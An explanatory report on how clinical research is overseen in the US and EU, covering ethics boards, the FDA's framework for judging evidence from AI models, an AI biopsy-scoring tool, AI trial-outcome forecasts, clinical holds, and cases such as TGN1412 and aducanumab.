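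Commercial boards can reply that they are quick and that one board can apply the same standard at every site. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, but university boards often rely on busy volunteers who meet less frequently. *Mind the gap*, an article on trials of brain implants, adds that commercial boards may have specialised staff, which could help with AI studies too. Many commercial boards also ban their members from owning shares in the company and keep sales staff away from decisions, though federal rules don't require boards to manage this kind of conflict of interest.

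University boards have conflicts as well, because their employers want research income. In a 2015 survey of university IRB members that GAO cites, a quarter of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study it affected. Without a measure of how well boards protect participants, nobody can show that commercial boards are worse. Closer oversight of them is still reasonable, because one lax company can approve far more trials than one lax university. According to GAO, the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

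The US could also make it harder for sponsors to shop around for approval by asking them about previous rejections, which would cost very little. A sponsor that one board has refused can generally try another, and in 2006 the FDA dropped the idea of making sponsors disclose earlier reviews. In the UK, a public body runs the NHS committees, which charge no fee, and the application form includes a question about previous rejections.

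### Effects on people outside the study

Under US rules, IRBs should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. IRBs protect the participants, and other bodies are supposed to deal with the consequences for everyone else.

AI research fits this division poorly because it can affect many people without having any participants. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. No IRB had to review the work because it took place on a computer. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used US program underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it used past spending on a patient's care to measure need. A review limited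 to the training records could easily have missed this harm, because it fell on future patients.

Supporters of a wider remit argue that the ethics committee is the only body that can already block research before it starts, so it should consider these effects too. But IRB members are unelected, and few know much about chemical weapons or health insurance. A board that could weigh political effects might refuse a study because its result could be unwelcome, for example by showing that a popular screening programme doesn't work. A wider remit would also add work for boards that already feel underprepared for parts of their current job. It would not affect research that never reaches a board unless the law also changed which projects need review.

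A separate panel avoids most of these problems. At Stanford University, researchers who want grants from its institute for human-centred AI must first describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments, and the institute releases the money only when the process is complete. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey felt the process had influenced the design of their project. That is encouraging, but it relies on the researchers' own judgement. A panel like this also reaches only people who apply for the grants, and it too would have missed the nerve agent experiment.

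## Judging evidence produced by an AI model

Ethics committees rely partly on the FDA's review of a drug, and the FDA increasingly has to judge evidence produced by AI models. Its drug and biologics centres received one submission with an AI component in 2016 and had received more than 1,000 by June 2026, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. In trials, sponsors use AI to choose patients, predict results and decide which outcomes to measure.

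A model that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another, so the FDA assesses whether a model is credible for one context of use, meaning the specific role it plays in answering a specific regulatory question. Credibility means trust, based on evidence, in the model's output for that context.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explains how a sponsor can earn trust in evidence produced by an AI model. Its main example is a hypothetical medicine, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify people at low risk so that they can go home after a dose.

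1. Define the question. Here, it is which participants are at low enough risk to leave after a dose.
2. Define the context of use. The sponsor describes what the model predicts, how staff will use the prediction and what other evidence they will consider. Drug A's model predicts the risk from each person's characteristics and laboratory results at the start, and nothing else decides who goes home.
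3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. Drug A's model scores high on both.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is credible. The plan describes the model, the data it learned from, and how the sponsor will test it on data that played no part in its development. A riskier model needs a more detailed plan and has to meet a stricter standard.
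5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan. The report may go to the FDA, or the company may keep it on file in case an inspector asks.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use. If it isn't, the sponsor can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the planned use.

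Model risk in step 3 depends little on how sophisticated the software is. In a second example from the FDA, an AI system inspects vials of an injectable drug to check that they contain the right amount. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium. A sponsor usually can't do much about how serious a mistake would be, but it can lower the model's influence by relying more on other evidence.

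### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to how Insilico found and designed rentosertib. It also does not cover AI used only to make a company more efficient, such as by drafting documents, unless that use affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

A model that predicts whether a compound is toxic is within scope if the sponsor submits the prediction as evidence. Such submissions may become more common. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes an FDA rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies with "nonclinical" ones, a category that expressly includes computer modelling. The rule takes effect on February 4, 2027, unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it. The FDA still judges each method by its context of use, and the rule does not make computer models equal to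 animal studies.

The FDA's website still labelled the guidance a draft in June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. In its Federal Register notice, the FDA promised to consider comments submitted by April 7, 2025 before starting on the final version. Even a final version would not be binding, so a company could use another method that met the requirements of the law.

Several senior officials have left the FDA, but PharmaVoice reported in July that the agency's policy on sponsors' use of AI had not changed. That month the FDA's drug centre added guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). Since November 16 the FDA has used "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new public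 documents to comply with an executive order, so readers may need to search for the new term. The change creates no new requirements for sponsors and does not alter existing guidance (FDA, 2026).

### Sending 1,000 participants home

The FDA gives no figures for Drug A, so these are invented. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who take the drug have the dangerous reaction. The model's sensitivity, the share of those 20 it flags as high risk, is 95% among people like those in its training data. A new trial recruits older people with weaker kidneys, and sensitivity falls to 80%. In both groups, the model correctly rates 90% of the 980 people who have no reaction as low risk, and they are sent home.

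| | Original population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Dangerous reactions in hospital | 19 | 16 |
| Dangerous reactions at home | 1 | 4 |
| People with no reaction sent home | 882 | 882 |
| Correct decisions overall | 90.1% | 89.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, because 98% of the participants would not have had the reaction anyway. A sponsor that reported only accuracy would show a drop of 0.3 percentage points, even though the number of people having a dangerous reaction at home had quadrupled. The FDA lists sensitivity among the measures a sponsor can report, and it is the most important one for Drug A.

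The sponsor should plan for this fall in sensitivity at step 4 and detect it at step 5. The plan has to explain how well the test data match the people the model will be used on. A mismatch, which the FDA calls data drift, can make a good model fail, so a test on younger participants from earlier trials would not be enough. If the sponsor has no records of older people who took Drug A, it can keep the first group of older participants in hospital and run the model silently, as in the silent studies that ethics committees review. It would then learn about the lower sensitivity before anyone went home.

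The right test can still be too small. If the test group has 20 reactions and the model flags 19, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 75% to 99.9%, so the true figure could easily be 80%. Flagging 38 out of 40 would raise the lower end to about 83%. But if 2% of people have the reaction, the sponsor would need about 2,000 participants to see 40 cases. In June, Hussein Ezzeldin, an FDA policy adviser, gave a related warning that AI models "are not good at finding rare events" (reported by Eglovitch).

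A sponsor that misses the problem in testing will learn about it from emergencies. With 95% sensitivity, there is less than a 2% chance that four or more of the 20 reactions would happen at home. Four would be a strong warning that sensitivity is lower, but by then four people would have been in danger.

At step 7, the sponsor could have a doctor examine everyone before they leave, set the model to keep more people in hospital, or stop using the model for older people. In this example the model avoids more than 880 nights in hospital, so the sponsor could accept a smaller reduction to make patients safer.

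### An AI tool for reading liver biopsies

Drug A is hypothetical, but regulators have already accepted an AI tool called AIM-NASH for use in real trials. It scores biopsies for MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, qualified the tool in March 2025, and the FDA did so in December 2025. Qualification means that any sponsor can use the tool for the accepted purpose without proving its value again. AIM-NASH was the first AI tool either agency qualified for drug development.

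Trials of MASH drugs usually compare biopsies taken before and after treatment. Pathologists score fat, inflammation, swollen cells (ballooning) and scarring, and the scores help determine who can join and whether the drug worked. But pathologists often disagree. In a 2020 study by Beth Davison and colleagues, three pathologists read biopsies from 339 people in a MASH trial. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.33 for inflammation, 0.48 for scarring, 0.52 for ballooning and 0.61 for fat. Of the participants, 46% would have been excluded by at least one of the three pathologists.

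PathAI, the US company that makes AIM-NASH, trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. In 2024 Janani Iyer and colleagues, many of them at PathAI, reported that the tool's agreement with a consensus of pathologists was between 0.62 and 0.74 on the same scale. Comparing this with the much lower figures from Davison and colleagues overstates the tool's advantage, because a consensus evens out individual mistakes and is easier to agree with than a single reader.

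The tool scored a perfect 1 for agreement with itself when it read the same images again. This consistency is useful in a trial because a patient's score won't depend on how tired a pathologist is. But a tool that made the same mistake every time would also score 1.

The FDA recommends that when a person works with a model, the sponsor should test the two together. Hanna Pulaski and colleagues did this in a *Nature Medicine* study of more than 1,400 biopsies from four MASH trials. Pathologists using the tool judged inflammation and ballooning more accurately than those without it, and were no worse, within a set margin, at judging fat and scarring. This is good evidence for the tool, but the study did not show an improvement in judging scarring, the feature that best predicts whether patients will die of liver disease.

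The EMA concluded that AIM-NASH readings checked by one pathologist varied less than the usual consensus readings by three. The pathologist looks at the biopsy and can accept or reject the tool's scores, and the FDA holds the pathologist responsible for the final reading. The EMA's opinion covers a fixed version of the tool, and major changes may need a new qualification.

Using one pathologist instead of three makes trials cheaper but removes two people who might have noticed a mistake. The remaining pathologist may be inclined to agree with a score already on the screen. A sponsor could check for this by having a second pathologist read a random sample of biopsies without seeing the tool's scores.

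A trial's result can also depend on who or what scores the biopsies. Iyer and colleagues used the tool to rescore biopsies from the ATLAS trial and found that the trial met goals it had missed when pathologists did the scoring. The tool may have detected a real benefit that inconsistent scoring had hidden. But a sponsor that could choose between the two sets of scores after seeing the results would be tempted to pick the more favorable one, so the trial plan should name the scoring method in advance.

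### Europe's approach and the joint principles

The EMA set out its approach in a reflection paper it completed in September 2024. The paper separates "high patient risk", where an AI error could harm someone in a trial, from "high regulatory impact", where the model's output could strongly affect the regulator's decision. These categories are similar, but not identical, to the FDA's consequence and influence. A program that sets doses in a small early trial could endanger patients but have little effect on whether a regulator later approves the drug.

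The EMA is stricter than the FDA about models that change. It wants sponsors to fix the model before pivotal trials, the large trials that support approval, while the FDA's draft has no general ban on models that change during these trials. The EMA may also ask for the training data, the model's full design and records of its development. The FDA asks for much of the same information about high-risk models.

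In January 2026 the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles, listed in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. They include a clear context of use, checks in proportion to risk, good records of data and attention to the model throughout its life. The principles are so general that a company could agree with all ten and still not know how many reactions to include in its test of Drug A's model. They do cover AI from early research to safety monitoring after approval, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

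| | FDA draft guidance | EMA reflection paper | Joint principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Excluded | Relevant if the results become part of the evidence | Early research included |
| Amount of checking | Depends on influence and consequence | Depends on patient risk and regulatory impact | Depends on risk |
| Models that change | Monitor and retest | Fix the model before a pivotal trial | Manage it throughout its life |
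| Legal force | None | None | None |

More detailed European rules are not imminent. EU regulators met with drug companies on October 5, 2026, to discuss AI under a work plan that runs to 2028. ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek* (2026) describes the meeting as a forum for discussion that adds no binding requirements.

The binding rules are the ordinary laws on medicines, which apply whatever tools a company uses. A sponsor has to prove that its drug is safe and effective, protect the people in its trials and keep reliable records. In April 2026, the FDA held a drug manufacturer responsible under these laws, sending a warning letter after the company used AI to write product specifications, procedures and control records. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that when inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its manufacturing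 process, its representatives allegedly said the AI had not told them about the requirement.

### Simulated trials: five right out of six

Some companies now use AI to predict how a trial will turn out before it ends. Emirates 24/7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?*, published in October 2026, describes forecasts by BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen. Its software simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and gives them a model of the drug. In July the company gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known. Five of the first six predictions were correct.

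Sharing the predictions in advance was good practice, since the company couldn't quietly drop its mistakes. But there were only six predictions, so the 83% accuracy (five correct) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 99.6%. Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

Of the six trials, two succeeded, three failed and one found only a weak benefit. If the weak benefit counts as a disappointment, someone who predicted disappointment every time would have been right four times out of six, compared with an average of three for a coin toss.

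BioinvestGPT's one mistake was predicting success for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. The drug did not reduce the risk of major heart attacks and strokes. The company later said that it had failed to account for inherited differences in the particle's size. That may be right, but the explanation was found after the result, so it needs testing on new trials.

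More predictions were due to be tested by the end of 2026. The company expected two Phase 3 trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab to fail, along with Phase 2 trials of zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Takeda's head of research, Andy Plump, said he had "immense confidence" in how zasocitinib works and didn't think AI was close to making definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen pointed out that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm that learned from past trials might predict failure too often. Both companies have an interest in their own drugs, but Gallagher's point is a good one. If all four predictions were right, the score would be nine out of ten, and the interval would still run from about 55% to 99.7%. With 50 correct out of 60, it would narrow to about 71% to 92%.

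How much this uncertainty matters depends on the context of use. An investor choosing among several drugs might reasonably give such a forecast some weight alongside other evidence, and that would be a commercial decision outside the FDA's guidance. If a sponsor wanted to submit a simulation instead of a trial in people, the model's influence and the consequence of an error would both be high, and six predictions would be far too few.

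Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, another simulation company, accepts that human trials will always be necessary. But he asks whether it is still ethical to put patients through a trial that will probably fail, and expects the answer to be no within a few years. It is true that patients in a failed trial may take risks for nothing, but cancelling trials because of a forecast can also mean losing drugs that work. Suppose 30 out of 100 Phase 3 trials would succeed, and a model predicts both successes and failures with 83% accuracy. Cancelling every trial with a bad forecast would avoid about 58 failures and lose about five working drugs. If the model's true accuracy were 36%, at the bottom of the interval, the same policy would avoid only 25 failures and lose 19 working drugs. Nobody would discover that the cancelled drugs worked, just as nobody discovers which good compounds an AI system has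 wrongly rejected in the laboratory.

### Secret data and sponsors who check themselves

The most obvious weakness of the FDA's framework is that the sponsor does most of the checking. The sponsor rates the risk of its own model, writes the plan, runs the tests and reports the results. The usual reply is that drug regulation has always worked this way. Companies run their own trials, and the FDA can ask for the data, inspect the sites and refuse approval. The FDA can also disagree with a sponsor's assessment of a model, and for high-risk models it may ask for all the information its framework lists.

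That reply is fairly convincing for a model that is central to an application, because FDA reviewers will examine it closely. It is less convincing for a model that the sponsor rates as low-risk, because the FDA may then ask for very little information, so a wrong rating is harder to discover. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating early but doesn't require it. Requiring this discussion for any model that affects participants' safety would be a modest change.

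Secrecy is a separate problem. At the June conference that Eglovitch covered, someone asked whether the FDA would publish information about the 1,000 submissions that involved AI. Anindita Saha of the FDA replied that some of it was confidential and that the agency was still working out how to share the rest. Companies have good reasons not to publish training data, which can include patients' records and trade secrets. But these reasons don't apply to a short summary of what the model did, how many people the sponsor tested it on, and how often it was wrong in each group.

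Sometimes even the sponsor doesn't know what a model learned from. The FDA asks sponsors that build on an existing model to identify its original training data, but the developers of the leading chatbots don't publish theirs in full. A sponsor can rely on test results instead only if the test data are new to the model. A sponsor that doesn't know the training data can't rule out that they include the published trials used in the test. Unpublished data from a recent trial would make a much better test. Crowell & Moring add that someone could tamper with training data, and tampering would be harder to detect if the data were hidden.

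Many drug companies have the opposite complaint, that the FDA's expectations are too vague and create unnecessary work. Tala Fakhouri, who helped write the guidance and now works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers, partly agrees. In Trang (2026), *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA’s guidance wrong*, Fakhouri says the FDA meant to be flexible, but companies read the guidance as cautiously as possible because they fear inspections. One large company wanted to use the AI model Claude to translate code between programming languages. It tried to apply FDA guidance from 2002, under which companies used to keep screenshots of every click, although generative AI doesn't always give the same answer twice. Fakhouri also blames inconsistency between FDA divisions and the job cuts that eliminated the policy office that explained new guidance to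 reviewers of new drugs.

Fakhouri wants the FDA to publish worked examples of how to validate AI tools, and Saha said companies had asked for them too. Examples would also help outsiders see what standard the FDA applies. According to National Law Review, the agency already has a public database of cases in which it considered alternatives to animal tests. The database carries a warning that accepting a method once doesn't mean approving it in general. A similar database for AI models could leave out trade secrets and still report the context of use, the test results and the FDA's decision.

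For common tasks, such as scoring liver biopsies, an independent body could go further and keep a set of test cases that no developer has seen, then test every company's model on them. No one would have to publish training data. This wouldn't work for a reaction that only Drug A causes, because only Drug A's sponsor would have the relevant records. The FDA would have to examine the sponsor's own test instead, and should insist on seeing the report before anyone relies on the model.

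## Authorising trials, stopping them and approving treatments

Drug law in the United States and the EU requires the same trials and the same proof whether software or chemists designed a compound. Human trials test what the compound does in the body, including whether a computer predicted it correctly. The software company Schrödinger designed a leukaemia drug with simulation and machine learning, then dropped it in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in the drug's first trial.

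### Permission for a first trial

In the United States, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. It contains the animal and laboratory results, the trial plan, and a description of how the company makes the drug. FDA reviewers have 30 days to object. If they don't, the trial can start without explicit FDA approval once an ethics committee has approved it. Later trials of the same drug don't require another 30-day wait. The sponsor can begin once it has submitted the new plan and an ethics committee has approved it, although the FDA can intervene at any time.

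In the EU, the sponsor makes one application for all the countries where the trial will run. One country leads the scientific assessment. Each country reviews matters such as consent forms and local hospitals, then issues a single decision that includes its ethics committee's opinion. The whole process takes up to about 60 days if nobody raises questions and 106 if somebody does. Gene therapies and some other biotech products can take up to 50 days more. The proposed Biotech Act would shorten these limits.

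Waiting for a regulator accounts for a small part of the delay. FDA (2026) says that completing a first-in-human trial takes up to two years in the US and much less time in China and Australia. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and the sponsor notifies the regulator.

In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot scheme to speed up the preparation of investigational new drug applications (INDs). Each sponsor prepares its IND with help from a research institution, and FDA reviewers look at each part as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole file. The FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs by December 18, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* stresses that the FDA keeps its safety standards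 and its power to stop a trial. Finding problems earlier seems sensible, but the partner can be a company that runs trials for drug makers and so has a commercial interest in trials going ahead. The FDA is considering formal accreditation for partners that show good judgement.

### TGN1412

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. The German company TeGenero had developed this antibody to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis by stimulating T cells, a type of immune cell. Parexel ran the trial, and the MHRA and an ethics committee had approved it. Six of the men received the drug and two received a placebo.

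The six volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the 50 mg per kilogram that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes all six were ill, as their immune systems released large amounts of signalling molecules. Their organs then began to fail. They all survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The MHRA found no fault in how the company had made the drug or in the dose the men received. The animal tests had failed to predict the men's reaction. Researchers later showed that the T cells responsible for it carry TGN1412's target in people but not in the species of monkey TeGenero had used. Staff started a new infusion every ten minutes, so all six men had the drug in little more than an hour, before the first man's reaction was clear. If staff had waited a day after the first dose, one man would have been injured instead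 of six.

An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff reported to the British government that December, and the EMA issued a guideline in 2007. For high-risk drugs, sponsors now start with the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of a fraction of the dose that was safe in animals. They also give the drug to one person first and wait before giving it to anyone else. The EMA tightened the guideline in 2017, after a trial in Rennes, France, in which one man died. Staff had given five other volunteers another dose the morning after he went into hospital.

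TGN1412 is awkward for both sides of the argument about animal tests. The FDA is cutting back on animal safety studies that it considers unnecessary, and Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists draft guidance on antibodies and cancer drugs. Supporters of the cuts can point out that TGN1412 had looked safe in monkeys. But TeGenero's tests on human cells had missed the danger too. British government scientists reproduced the reaction in human cells only after they changed the test, for example by fixing the antibody to a surface. An AI model trained on the original results would probably have predicted that the drug was safe.

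### Inspections and clinical holds

During a trial, the sponsor's own monitors do most of the checking. FDA inspectors compare patients' records with the data the sponsor reported, but usually after the trial has ended and the sponsor has applied for approval. The health department's inspector general reported in 2010 that the FDA had inspected 1.9% of US trial sites and 0.7% of foreign ones in a year. Inspectors tend to pick the sites that matter most to the result, so they cover a larger share of the data than of the sites.

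Journal articles often leave out problems that inspectors find in trials. In 2015 the journalist Charles Seife identified 57 published trials in which the FDA had found serious problems at a site, such as false data. Only three of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems.

Foreign inspections matter for rentosertib because all 47 centres in its Phase 3 trial are in China. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) notes the FDA's growing concern about how foreign sites conduct trials. The FDA can approve a drug on foreign data alone, but only if the data apply to American patients and inspectors can check them. In 2022 its outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial took place only in China, needed more trials before approval. The FDA then rejected it. A good result for rentosertib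 in 2029 may therefore not be enough for US approval.

The FDA's strongest power over a trial is the clinical hold, an order that it may not start or continue. Reviewers can impose one if participants face an unreasonable risk, if the sponsor has sent too little information to judge the risk, or if the doctors running the trial aren't qualified. They can also put a Phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its design clearly can't answer the research question. A partial hold might stop only the highest dose. The FDA can give the order by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has dealt with every problem, the FDA has 30 days to answer. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, then at the FDA, reported in 2016 that about 9% of the new INDs (applications to test a drug in people) they studied had gone on hold.

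A hold can take effect the same day, but the FDA first has to learn of the problem. Sponsors have seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions. So the trial's own doctors have to act when one patient's liver tests worsen. The public often never hears of a hold, because the FDA generally keeps investigational new drug applications confidential and leaves any announcement to the company.

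### Stopping a trial early

In most large trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is on the drug, so they can't tell whether it is doing harm overall. A data monitoring committee can, because it sees the results for each treatment group as they build up. It is a small group of independent doctors and statisticians, sometimes with a patient or an ethicist. The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's advice. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research, and many small early trials don't have one.

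A trial can stop early because the drug is harmful, because it clearly works, or because it has little chance of succeeding (futility). Stopping for success needs strict rules agreed beforehand. If a committee checked the results for an ineffective drug five times, at equal intervals, and declared a difference whenever the p-value fell below 0.05, it would be wrong about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single check. The O'Brien–Fleming method, a common solution, requires far stronger evidence early on. With five checks, the p-value has to be below about 0.00001 at the first, 0.008 at the third and 0.041 at the last. Committees usually accept weaker evidence when stopping a trial for harm.

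The AZT trial ended early in 1986 on such a committee's advice, because almost all the deaths had been among patients on placebo. Continuing would have been hard to defend. But the results of trials stopped early for success tend to overstate the treatment's benefit, because the trials stop when the results look especially good. In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 of these trials with 424 similar ones that had not stopped early. The difference they found would make a true 20% cut in risk look like a 43% cut. Stopping early also leaves less time to detect side effects.

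### The rule of three

A drug can cause a harm that nobody in its trial suffers. If the harm's true rate is p, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 300 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

| People who took the drug without the harm | Highest plausible rate | Cases if 100,000 people then take it |
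|---|---|---|
| 54 (rentosertib, Phase 2a) | About 5% | About 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The rule covers only harms that nobody in the trial had. It is harder to detect when a drug makes a common illness more frequent. If 2% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises this to 3%, a trial with 300 people in each group would have, on average, six heart attacks on placebo and nine on the drug. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

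Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug, such as pregnant women and patients with several other diseases, and a 52-week trial can't reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. Doctors may find such harms only after approval. These gaps affect all drugs, but trials of an AI-designed drug may be more likely to miss a harm if the drug's target is new. Companies know which side effects to look for in a familiar type of drug, but they have much less experience with TNIK, a new target in fibrosis.

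The FDA's pilot scheme can show whether the new route is faster, but it is too small to show whether it is as safe. By the same arithmetic, even if none of its ten first trials had a serious accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Who approves a drug

After the trials, FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists review the application, often rerunning the sponsor's analyses from the data on individual patients. For difficult cases, the FDA may also call an advisory committee of outside experts, often with a patient representative, which debates the evidence in public and takes a non-binding vote. A senior FDA official signs the decision and can overrule the reviewers.

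In the EU, a committee of national experts at the EMA gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the decision.

| Decision | Who decides | Who advises | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, US | FDA and an ethics committee, each with a veto | The sponsor's own experts | Often little; Phase 1 trials need no public registration |
| First trial, EU | Each country | Its ethics committee | An entry in a public database |
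| Clinical hold | FDA | FDA reviewers | Usually only what the company announces |
| Stopping early | Sponsor | Data monitoring committee | The sponsor's announcement |
| Approval, US | FDA | Sometimes an advisory committee | The FDA's reviews, after approval |
| Approval, EU | European Commission | EMA committee | A report, even after a refusal |

For years, the FDA didn't publish the letters in which it rejected drugs, and companies described the reasons poorly. Peter Lurie and colleagues, all then at the FDA, reported in 2015 that companies' press releases covered only 14% of the points in 61 of these letters. The FDA started publishing the letters in July 2025, but Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported in November that it seemed to have paused. A pause is hard to justify, because publication costs little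 and lets patients in trials of similar drugs learn what went wrong.

### Aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab to remove amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Two identical Phase 3 trials enrolled about 3,300 people. In March 2019 the company stopped both for futility, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Seven months later, Biogen said that a fuller set of data showed a benefit in one trial. In that trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, while the other trial still showed no benefit.

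In November 2020, the FDA's advisory committee voted on whether the favourable trial, taken alone, gave strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight members said no, one said yes and two were uncertain. Ten then voted against using the trial as the main evidence for approval, with one uncertain and nobody in favour.

Patients and relatives asked for approval at the public hearing, and the Alzheimer's Association campaigned for it. The association, which received a small part of its income from Biogen donations, argued that people with a fatal disease that no treatment slowed should be free to take the chance. Other speakers, including the consumer group Public Citizen, opposed approval. About 40% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds on their scans, mostly without symptoms.

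In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, the route that began with HIV drugs and relies on a substitute measure. The substitute was amyloid removal, which the FDA had told the committee it wasn't using as evidence of benefit. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

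Staff of two House of Representatives committees investigated the FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm for 18 months and called the process "rife with irregularities". Their December 2022 report counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, not all of which the FDA had properly recorded. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, so the advisers did not get a fully independent account from the regulator. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route in three weeks.

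By then the drug had largely failed. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year, which even the Alzheimer's Association called unacceptable. Some large hospitals refused to give it, the EMA's committee rejected it, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for it only in trials. Sales in 2021 came to $3 million. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the follow-up trial meant to settle whether it worked.

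The FDA officials who favoured approving aducanumab may have been partly right about amyloid. A similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a well-run trial, and in 2023 an advisory committee voted 6 to 0 that the trial showed a benefit. But the committee had wanted a trial of that quality for aducanumab.

### Taking an approval back

Withdrawal is slower than approval. The FDA has to offer the company a hearing, unless the health secretary declares an imminent hazard. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, which should have ended its use, but the company fought to keep it on sale and women took it for another four years. Advisers voted 14 to 1 against it in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew it in April 2023.

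Congress shortened the procedure in December 2022 and let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The timing matters because patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor.

### Fewer committee meetings, more changes at the top

Despite the aducanumab case, the FDA seems to be relying less on its advisers. In September 2025 the head of its drug centre said he was considering ending advisory meetings on individual drugs, which he saw as redundant and a lot of work. The FDA held seven meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, and went against three of the seven votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. That is 43%, up from 16% in the previous five years. With so few meetings, the rise could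 be due to chance, since three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9% of the time at the old rate. The fall in the number of meetings is stronger evidence that the FDA is relying less on its advisers.

The next meeting on a drug was on April 30, 2026, after a gap of nine months. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that advisers voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7 to 1 for a new use of another. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, made the best argument there for keeping the meetings. He argued that when people think the FDA got an approval wrong, they can often consult a public record, which in many cases is the transcript of a committee meeting.

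Committees don't always urge caution, and their advice depends heavily on who sits on them. In July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides favoured by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s political movement, despite little evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). RAPS's *Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties to pharma-backed advocacy* describes a study which found that, at some meetings, more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had links to groups with active industry ties. On September 30, 2026, FDA (2026) began a national search for new experts and consumer representatives, who will help only if the agency asks them about actual drugs.

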